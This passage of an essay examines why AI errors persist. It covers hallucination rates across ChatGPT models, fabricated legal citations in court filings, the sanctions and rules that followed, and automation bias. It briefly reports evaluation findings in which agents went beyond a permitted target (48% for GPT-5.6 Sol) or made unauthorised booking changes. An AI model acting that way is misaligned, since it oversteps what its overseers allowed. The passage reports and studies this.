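which simplifies to p > t. A target of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three) and 90% means nine. Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

Adding another hallucination test would probably not be enough. Kalai and colleagues note that a developer can use a single test to stop a model from opening every reply with "Certainly", because no other score depends on that habit. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on nearly every major benchmark. Crovitz's argument about paying customers may have left out this penalty. Customers want accurate answers, but many choose a model by its ranking.

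When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs the *SimpleQA Verified* benchmark, it tells each model that "there's no penalty for being wrong", asks for its best guess, and reports the share of questions answered correctly. Google, which developed the benchmark, uses a score that also reflects how often the model is right when it attempts an answer. Epoch AI's method is a sensible way to measure how much a model knows, since a cautious model may know things it declines to say, but the resulting ranking favours models that guess.

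Kalai and colleagues infer the effect of scoring from incentives. They did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare them, so they have not shown how much hallucination scoring causes. There is evidence, though, that developers can get models to admit uncertainty more often instead of guessing. On a test of factual questions in several languages, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, gave wrong answers to 12.1%, the lowest rate of the models compared, and answered "Unsure" to 55.2% (*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card), which leaves about a third answered correctly. For a legal brief, a model that says "Unsure" instead of guessing is a great improvement, but it isn't what most people picture when they expect the next model to stop making mistakes.

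### LinkedIn and the last five per cent

People also expect quick solutions because the first part of the work often is quick. A team at LinkedIn spent about six months building an AI feature to help members assess job adverts, improve their profiles and prepare for interviews. The basic design, which sent each question to a specialised agent, retrieved relevant information and wrote an answer, was easy to build. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work*, about 80% of the product worked within the first month. Reaching 95% took four more months, and the team found each further percentage point a challenge.

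Anyone extrapolating from the first month would have expected to finish in about a week. The rate at which errors fell gives a better estimate. If 80% and 95% are read as shares of good answers, the bad ones fell from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100 over four months, halving every two months. At that pace, reaching one in 100, the standard that LinkedIn's team thought such a product needed, would have taken nearly five more months, and the pace was already slowing.

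Several things slowed the later work. People had to score the answers, and the team needed guidelines so that different people would give the same score. Automatic scoring was good enough only for a rough first check by developers. Prompting the model to reason step by step reliably improved its answers but made them slower and more expensive. The team did nearly eliminate one class of error. The model kept making the same formatting mistakes, so engineers wrote ordinary code to correct them, and the formatting error rate fell to 0.01%.

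This was one team working with models that are now old, and a team starting today would probably get past 80% much sooner. But the last few per cent would probably still take longer than the first month suggested, because common requests are the easiest to find and test. If the system handles questions about interview preparation badly, the team sees it on the first day because many members ask them. Few members ask whether a nursing licence from the Philippines is valid for a job in Ohio, and a team may need thousands of conversations to come across all the questions of that kind.

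Demonstrations hide rare failures. If a product answers 80% of questions well, a ten-question demonstration goes perfectly about 11% of the time. That rises to about 60% for a product that answers 95% well, and 90% for one that answers 99% well. A buyer who watches one flawless demonstration therefore can't tell a product that fails one time in twenty from one that fails one time in a hundred. A presenter who chooses the questions in advance can make even the 80% product look perfect.

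A new model usually comes with a demonstration of something no earlier model could do. This is real evidence of a new ability, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will succeed in everyday use, when questions may be badly worded.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Waiting for the next model would at least be safe if each model made fewer errors than the last. Liu and colleagues tested whether this holds for fabricated legal citations. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (released in late 2025), 92 prompts asking for documents like those in which courts had found invented cases. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people without a lawyer were most likely to use these models. They then checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and a free archive of court opinions, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the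 case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case.

| Model | Hallucinated citations | Chance that a document with ten citations contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the true figures lower.

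These results can support either optimism or pessimism about newer models. GPT-5.1 invented citations about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5, but more than five times as often as the best version of GPT-4o, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A law office that tested GPT-4o in 2024, found it acceptable and then let the product update automatically would have ended up with a worse tool for citations.

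The amount of checking also grew, because newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to verify. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Under Kalai and colleagues' theory, models should get rare facts like these obscure cases wrong. But obscurity can't fully explain the later rise in errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and made the fewest errors.

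The same OpenAI tests that produced the 7.3% figure for GPT-5 also show that progress can reverse. In the "Thinking" versions of the models, the share of answers with a major error rose to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of individual claims that were wrong went from 1.1% to 1.5%, then to 0.8%. These swings are much smaller than in the legal test, and the errors are much rarer, partly because everyday questions involve fewer obscure facts. Still, someone who upgraded from GPT-5 a month before GPT-5.2 came out got a model that made more errors.

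Results for later models show more progress. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Review*. These figures can't be compared with the 0.8% for GPT-5.2's claims, because rates depend heavily on which questions the test includes. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations on cases that users had flagged, which are likely to be harder than ordinary conversations.

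GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. It ranked second on a combined index of benchmark scores, but early testers complained of unstable behaviour and more hallucinations, as the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). One well-known entrepreneur called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its release, which is too soon to have measured an error rate. Careful tests may show that the early testers were wrong, but after GPT-5.1 nobody should assume so.

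Demir's test of legal holdings compares models across a longer gap. Models had to choose what a cited case decided from a list of options, and sometimes none of them was right. When the list included the right answer, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, chose it 67% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna, a small model from September 2026, chose it 78% of the time. When Demir removed the right answer, GPT-4o mini still chose a wrong holding 86% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 67% of the time. Luna ran on its lowest reasoning setting, so it can probably do better. Even so, after two years of progress, the newer model still usually guessed when it should have declined to answer.

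### What improved in agents

Agents have also improved unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues found a small overall gain in reliability, with some parts improving much more than others.

Recent models are better calibrated than earlier ones, meaning their stated confidence is closer to how often they succeed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 customer requests, says it is 80% confident in each, and completes 80 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but a manager can't tell which 20 requests to check because the agent gave the same figure for all of them. To be useful for checking, its confidence also has to be higher on the tasks where it succeeds, a property called discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that involve web browsing and files, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

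Agents built on the newest models also broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents changed bookings without authority, charged the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of company policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common failure. The agents also handled software tool timeouts and errors well, but a harmless rewording of the request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", still threw some of them off.

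Consistency across repeated runs barely improved, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, so its approach varies more between runs. A company that moves to a more capable model may therefore have more requests succeed overall but find it harder to predict which ones will fail.

### The case that the pessimists are out of date

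In the same 2023 article that reported Altman's forecast, the linguist Emily Bender said of hallucination, "This isn't fixable." She argued that language models only ever make things up, and that when their text is correct, "that is by chance". Three years later, chance cannot explain what the models get right. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. Someone who formed a view of AI errors in 2023, or even early 2025, and has not tested a model since may be badly mistaken about what it gets wrong.

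The theoretical argument for permanent errors is also weaker than it sounds. Some researchers have proved that any language model must hallucinate on some input, but the proof doesn't establish how often people ask the questions a model gets wrong. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argues that this kind of inevitability can't explain the errors people meet in practice. If a model failed on one question in a trillion, the theorem would still be true and almost no one would notice. Kalai and colleagues' bound is a stronger argument because it concerns how often models make errors, but it applies to models fresh from pretraining, which no company sells as finished products.

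Training can also change behaviour quickly. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A manager who concluded from the incident that agents can't respect limits would have been wrong about the next model.

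Some of the evidence for slow progress comes from faulty tests. Of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. On the 26 sound tasks alone, every agent was more accurate, and the agents' confidence matched their results much better. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key looks both mistaken and overconfident. Similarly, the legal researchers who built STARA found that many of its apparent errors were omissions in the official answers.

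Consistency must eventually improve as accuracy rises. The consistency score described earlier averages (2p − 1)² over tasks. Because this curve bends upwards, the score can never be lower than the curve's value at the average success rate. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time must therefore score at least 0.96², or 0.92, on consistency. At a 75% success rate, the minimum is only 0.25. Inconsistency is a separate problem on tasks that agents usually but not always complete, and it largely disappears on tasks that they almost always complete.

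These arguments show that errors can be reduced, but not that every kind of error is falling at the same speed. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also much faster, but it still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. The table compares the changes on different tests.

| Kind of error | Earlier model | Later model |
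|---|---|---|
| Miscounting the letters in a word | DeepSeek-V3: wrong in ten of ten attempts | DeepSeek-R1: reliably right |
| Going beyond the permitted target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Inventing legal citations | GPT-3.5: about 25% | GPT-4o: 1.23%, then GPT-5.1: 6.57% |
| Major factual error in a chat answer | GPT-5: 7.3% | GPT-5.2: 5.8% |
| Choosing a legal holding when none is right | GPT-4o mini: 86% | GPT-6 Luna: 67% |

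The errors that fell furthest are ones a developer can check automatically. A program can count letters, verify a sum or record which computer an agent connected to, so a developer can give a model thousands of practice tasks and reward each correct result. This is harder when the right answer is an obscure fact or when the model should say that no answer exists. Most benchmarks also give no credit for saying so. This explanation fits the table, but five comparisons from different tests are too few to prove it.

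The second part of Bender's 2023 forecast has held up better than the first. She said that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining failures would probably be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them. The cases that newer ChatGPT models cite are harder to check than the landmark decisions GPT-3.5 tended to cite. A lawyer could catch many of an early chatbot's inventions by finding that a famous-sounding case did not exist, but with a newer one she may have to read a little-known appeal from 1987 to discover that it decided something other than what the chatbot claimed.

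## The belief that penalties and warnings will end fabricated citations

Even if AI tools keep inventing some cases, courts can put pressure on the people who file them. Whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, and a lawyer with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. A few painful fines and some bad publicity should therefore make checking routine. Many people expected this after the first famous incident, in 2023.

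### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in 2022 over a knee injury on a 2019 flight, after the two-year limit set by an international treaty had passed. His lawyers argued that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the limit, and they cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *Will AI hold up in court?* (Roberts, 2025) reports that the judge fined the two lawyers $5,000, the first punishment of its kind. They had vouched for the cases in sworn statements even after the airline and the court questioned them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) attributes the sanctions to this persistence rather than to the use of ChatGPT.

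The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that he hoped the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. Two years later Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called this naive. A new database already listed 116 such cases from 12 countries, 20 from that month alone. The British barrister Matthew Lee instead thought that better technology would soon end the problem, when he knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025. In October 2026 his list reached a hundred entries, some confirmed and some only suspected, and Lee (2026) wrote in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he had been wrong.

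The warning reached judges. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* up to 289 times, according to UNC Law Library. It is less clear how many of the people who file court documents had heard of it, and those who had may still not think of it late at night when a chatbot produces exactly the case they need.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025 after noticing while teaching that there was little data on the subject. Its total has grown twentyfold in eighteen months. The figures in the table come from Willison, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's page, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

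| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 29 May 2026 | 1,522 | 5.4 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 4.6 |

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal has found, or implied, that a party relied on material an AI made up. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough. A brief counts once however many invented cases it contains, and a fabrication that nobody noticed doesn't count.

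Some of the growth could come from better detection. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Better searching should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024, and it hasn't. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) counts 11 US cases in the database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July. The low early counts are good evidence that Charlotin hasn't simply become better at searching. But judges may have become better at noticing invented cases, since a judge who missed one in 2023 left no decision for anyone to find.

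Courts also rule on fabricated citations long after the filings. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court about fabricated quotations in January 2026. In July the judge ordered the other side to explain, and in November he or she ruled on sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes another Delaware decision from November 2026, about a 2025 brief. Even if every lawyer in America had started checking citations this summer, courts would still be ruling on the spring's briefs well into 2027.

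Charlotin's count has begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. At the end of December 2025 the database held 712 cases. By October 2026, according to Demir, it held 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. Charlotin must have added about 230 of those older cases, roughly a quarter, after 2025 ended. If the third-quarter count is equally incomplete, the true figure is closer to 500 than 376, and there was no fall. The gap is probably smaller than that, because Charlotin had already had some weeks to catch up. The figures for the first half of 2027 should show whether the decline is real.

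### Who files them

As of June 2026, about 60% of the US cases involved self-represented litigants and 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library. In Lee's UK collection, 64% of entries involved people or companies without a lawyer, 18% involved lawyers, and 18% were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many documents each group files with the help of AI.

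The lawyers in the database mostly work alone or in small firms. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and government offices she identified, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 of the decisions named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved Lexis's, so some of these lawyers were paying for a specialist product that searches real cases.

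Small practices are common in the American legal profession, which accounts for part of the 90%. But Roberts cites a survey of more than 2,800 legal professionals in which 39% of lawyers at large firms said they used AI in 2024, compared with 21% of all respondents. Large firms seem to use AI more but appear in the database less. They have junior lawyers and librarians who can check citations, and subscriptions to the necessary databases, while a solo practitioner with a full caseload has no such staff and often no subscription.

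Five lawyers appeared in Pfefferkorn's sample more than once, and one family lawyer appeared four times in 30 days. His four appearances don't prove that punishment fails to deter the people punished, because courts rule some time after a filing and he may have filed all four documents before the first ruling.

### What lawyers told the courts

If a lawyer didn't know that chatbots invent cases, a warning could have prevented a fabricated citation. In 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* gathered lawyers' explanations from dozens of court records. The explanations fall into roughly four groups.

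| Explanation | Example | What might prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tool invents sources | A California lawyer, fined $10,000, said he had been unaware that AI often fabricates legal sources | Training, or a warning inside the product |
| Did not know the tool was AI | A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her citations in a Westlaw product without understanding that it used AI | Clear labels, and a separate place to look up cases |
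| Ran out of time | An Indiana lawyer with three days to file had no time to review his paralegal's draft | An automatic lookup that takes seconds |
| Relied on someone else's draft | A Florida lawyer hired a freelance paralegal, read the brief and filed it without checking the authorities | A rule that the drafter hands over every case cited |

Often one lawyer gave several explanations. A South Carolina lawyer who used Microsoft's Copilot pleaded both haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology".

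Lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A lawyer who knows about AI hallucinations can still sign a draft without knowing that AI was used to write it, so another warning about chatbots would achieve little. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone learned that his law clerk had drafted a response with AI. He banned AI from his office and told staff to give him a printout of every case they cited, with the relevant passage highlighted. The printouts are the better idea because they work even if someone ignores the ban.

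People can also use AI without deciding to. In New York, a clerk told her employer that she had used Google for her research. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in internet search results. Someone who has often been warned not to trust ChatGPT may not apply that warning to a search engine she has used for twenty years.

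Lawyers offer these explanations to judges who are deciding whether to punish them, so some are surely untrue. Ignorance was the most convenient excuse in 2023 because it was plausible. Restrepo and colleagues describe how it has become less convincing since 2024, as the American Bar Association and several state bars told lawyers that they must understand the limits of AI before using it. Some of the latest offenders plainly did understand those limits. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

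### Larger fines, and how often courts impose them

The largest penalties have grown quickly. The fine in *Mata* was $5,000. In December 2025 a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being candid or apologetic enough, and in Illinois a court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found the fake citations. Bloomberg Government reports that the largest sums come from orders to pay the other side, because opponents have learned to ask for the cost of their hours. By April 2026 the record was probably the $109,700 in sanctions and costs that a federal court had ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*.

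Some lawyers have also been suspended from practice. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months, and the Board of Immigration Appeals extended the suspension to the immigration courts in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). In July an Ontario tribunal became possibly the first in Canada to suspend a lawyer partly over AI use (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*). In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and several other violations (Court News Ohio, 2026, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*).

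All three lawyers had also been dishonest about their errors. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often than those who misled the court or blamed others. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reports that judges in many of 23 cases advised lawyers to admit such errors promptly. Courts punish dishonesty about the error at least as much as the error itself. That probably encourages honesty afterwards, but it weakens the incentive to check citations beforehand, because a careless lawyer can expect leniency if he confesses.

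Most people in the database pay nothing. In 2025, US courts imposed a monetary sanction in 97 of 524 cases, or 19%. In 2026, up to late July, they did so in 58 of 668, or 9%. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3%. These are Langham's own figures, and they seem to contradict her claim that judges' patience has evaporated. The drop is partly due to timing, because some of the 2026 cases were still open and fines may follow. Even so, the record fines in the news are unusual, as the typical fine in both years was between $1,000 and $5,000.

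The 50 newest entries on Charlotin's page at the end of May 2026 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Thirty involved self-represented litigants. Of those, 22 received a warning, a reprimand or no recorded penalty, and three had to pay money, at most $1,000. Courts also differ in how severely they respond. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions, and contrasts it with Texas courts that impose them.

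A rough calculation shows why rare fines may not change much. Suppose a lawyer saves $300 worth of time by not checking a brief. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the brief contains an invented case, that someone notices half of the time, and that a judge who learns of it imposes a fine one time in five, as in 2025. The chance of a fine is then

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005,

or one in 200. A fine of $5,000 costs the lawyer $25 on average, far less than the time saved, and it would have to reach $60,000 to match it. Few lawyers think this way, of course, and the sum leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension. But the same arithmetic points to a cheaper remedy than enormous fines. If software cuts the cost of checking from $300 to $10, even the $25 is enough to make checking worthwhile.

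Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers to pay attention. That could work on lawyers who don't check citations because they want to save time. It would have little effect on those who don't know an AI was involved, and even less on people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose, may be unable to pay a fine, and are unlikely to read the legal press.

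### New rules on citations

Courts and bar associations have started to write the duty to check citations into their rules. The Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May 2026, and filings must now include verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. The State Bar of California has proposed changing the rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify their citations. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would be declaring that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

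Lawyers already had these duties. American federal courts have long required anyone who signs a filing to certify that it is based on a reasonable inquiry into the law, and judges used existing rules in *Mata* and most cases since. The new rules may still help, because the reminder comes at the moment of signing and reaches people who have never heard of *Mata*, including people without a lawyer if the court's form is in plain language. Pfefferkorn would like every court to make signers declare that they understand AI can be wrong, but expects some lawyers to sign and still file invented cases.

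Other courts ask for disclosure instead. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, told Michigan Public that such rules will soon be useless because AI is becoming part of nearly all the software lawyers use, so every brief will carry the label. A notice on every brief would not help judges decide which ones to check.

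Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a more practical proposal, by Shay Elbaum, that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. Someone who has to find the case will discover if it doesn't exist. A lawyer could get around this by asking the chatbot for the text as well. The judge in *Mata* attached a copy of one of the invented decisions to his ruling. But anyone who submitted a chatbot's text as a copy of the case today could hardly claim it was an innocent mistake.

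All of these measures assume that a judge or an opponent will eventually catch the error, which doesn't always happen. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that in 2025 a Georgia appeals court canceled an order by a trial judge who had sided with a party relying on apparently invented cases. The same year, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. Langham counts four US cases involving judges in 2025 and four more by late July 2026. In one of them, *H.C. v. Contreras*, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and the judge as the source of the errors, and a California appeals court reversed the judgment. Eight cases are few, but an error in a judge's order is harder to contain than one in a brief, because other people will treat the order as law.

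### Why the count can rise while everyone improves

The growth of the database seems to show that warnings and fines have failed, and perhaps that the tools have not improved either. It shows neither. The number of fabricated citations that people file depends on three things:

filed fabrications = AI-drafted citations × fabrication rate × share of fabrications nobody catches before filing.

The table gives three imaginary years.

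| | AI-drafted citations | Fabrication rate | Share not caught | Fabrications filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 5% | 20% | 10,000 |
| Year 2, better tools and more use | 10 million | 1% | 20% | 20,000 |
| Year 3, more careful users too | 10 million | 1% | 10% | 10,000 |

Between the first and second years, the tools become one-fifth as likely to fabricate a citation, but people use them ten times as much, so the number of fabrications doubles. In the third year, fines and warnings halve the share that goes uncaught. The total returns to its first-year level, and a newspaper comparing the first and third years could report that nothing had worked.

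The database count also depends on a fourth factor, the share of filed fabrications that a court notices and writes about. If that share is 3%, Year 2 produces about 600 decisions, assuming one fabrication per case. If judges become more alert and the share rises to 6%, the same filings produce 1,200. The share can also fall, because a judge who has seen many invented cases may strike the next one without writing about it. Charlotin, who was adding five or six cases a day by December 2025, told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". A falling count is therefore also weak evidence, even though it agrees with tests in which newer models invented fewer cases than GPT-3.5 did.

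Several people argue that the problem is small. Roberts calls the offenders outliers and says the vast majority of lawyers who use AI check its citations before filing. Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, has taken the same view. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from Clio, which sells software to lawyers, compares some 955 documented hallucinations with the roughly 40 million US court cases begun since the start of 2023, a rate of about one per 41,000 cases.

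That denominator is too large, because most of the 40 million cases probably never contained a brief written with AI help and so could not have contained an AI's invented citation. If 1% of them did contain such a brief, the rate is 955 in 400,000, or about one in 420. If courts also notice and write about only one incident in ten, then about one AI-assisted case in 42 contained a fabrication. Both assumptions are guesses, and different ones would change the answer a lot in either direction. With the present data, "outliers" is a reasonable guess about lawyers, but no one has measured it.

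A random sample of filings would settle the matter. Researchers could draw several thousand briefs from each quarter since 2021, look up every citation in a complete database, and report the share that don't exist, separately for lawyers and for people representing themselves. Briefs from before ChatGPT would show how often people made such mistakes without AI. Researchers could also survey the same filers about their AI use to calculate how often fabricated citations occur among those who use it. This requires no new technology, but court records are expensive to collect, and a person would have to check each citation that fails the lookup.

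Florida has a new verification rule and many other states don't, so the rule's effect can be tested. If the share of invented citations in Florida's filings fell after May 2026 by more than it fell in those states, that would suggest the rule helped. Lawyer Ex Machina also mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would save Charlotin some work and produce a better count of sanctions, but it wouldn't reveal how many fabrications went unnoticed.

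### Fabricated references in scholarship

Researchers have checked scientific papers for fabricated citations on a large scale, but nobody has done the same for court filings. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, including the preprint server arXiv and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. References to works that don't exist rose sharply once language models came into wide use. Yin's conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 such references.

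That is about 200 times the number of court decisions Charlotin had recorded by the end of that year. But Yin counted every invented reference in the papers, whether or not anyone had noticed it, while Charlotin counts only cases in which somebody got caught. The comparison is perhaps only a weak hint of what a full search of court filings might find, because opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes in a brief.

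Academic papers have no opposing lawyer to check their citations. Peer reviewers judge the argument and seldom look up the references, and a reader who can't find one usually assumes the library is at fault. A conference can reject a paper with invented references and a journal can retract it, which can hurt a young researcher as much as a fine hurts a lawyer. But these penalties depend on detection, and Yin found that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of the errors.

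The invented references were also spread thinly over many papers, so punishing the worst offenders would remove only a small share. They were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose style suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career authors. Pfefferkorn similarly found errors concentrated among solo lawyers, who also have fewer colleagues to catch them.

Scholars may have more to gain than lawyers from automatic checks at submission, because publishers receive every manuscript electronically and can look up every reference before an editor reads it. Like the lookups of court cases, these checks would wrongly flag some genuine references and fail to catch authors who misdescribe real works. Banning AI is less promising. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports an Australian lawyer's view that a strict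 ban in the courts could not plausibly be enforced because so many people use these tools, and suggests that the same may be true of science.

### Real cases, wrongly described

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that invented cases are the easiest fabrications for verification tools to catch. Warnings and penalties that concentrate on them may therefore change the kind of error more than the number of errors. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law.

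The 50 entries from May 2026 partly support this. In 42 of them the court found something invented, usually a case. In 36 it found a false quotation or a misdescribed source, and 30 contained both kinds of error. Six contained only misquotations or misdescriptions. Invented cases had not disappeared, but judges who found one usually found subtler errors in the same document. Filings with only subtle errors are also less likely to reach the database, because judges are less likely to notice those errors.

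*Leiske v. Kidd* shows how a lawyer can respond to being caught without repairing the error. The brief cited real cases, but it contained invented quotations and legal propositions that the cases didn't support. The day after the defendants pointed this out, the lawyer who signed it admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions. When the defendants objected again, he complained that they should have spoken to him before going to the court. The judge replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" about fabricated quotations.

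A busy reader who had learned from *Mata* to make sure that every case exists would have passed both versions of that brief.

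## The belief that human checking will catch the errors

Courts that require verified citations rely on a person to catch the AI's errors. Health systems are planning similar checks for diagnoses, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. In a brief, AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, points out that this approach assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

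### Overreliance, justified trust and automation bias

Whether someone has overrelied on AI, as defined earlier, depends on what a reasonable check would have caught. Researchers often use a simpler definition. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) counts any acceptance of an incorrect AI prediction as overreliance, and any rejection of a correct one as underreliance. Experimenters can count both easily, but the counts don't show whether the person could reasonably have judged the prediction correctly.

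Accepting an output without checking it can be sensible. Suppose a pharmacy's software is right about drug interactions 999 times in 1,000, and a pharmacist who looks them up by hand is right 990 times. If she has time for only one method, she should use the software, even though she will accept about one wrong answer in 1,000. Her trust is justified because it matches the software's record. But if a patient's chart plainly contradicts the software and she follows the software anyway, she is overrelying on it.

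Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a doctor prescribes the drug the AI suggested although the chart lists an allergy to it. In an omission error, the doctor misses the allergy because the AI didn't mention it.

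Overreliance has causes other than automation bias. A paralegal who files a chatbot's citations without opening any of the cases never looked for other evidence, so she hasn't preferred the machine to it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people divide limited attention. If they are right, someone can know that a system makes mistakes and still miss one.

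### Why careful people miss errors

People often judge a document by its surface, so a contract full of spelling mistakes makes them suspect that the terms are wrong too. Language models remove that warning sign because they write false statements as smoothly as true ones. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators often confused qualities such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers, even though their task was to find faults.

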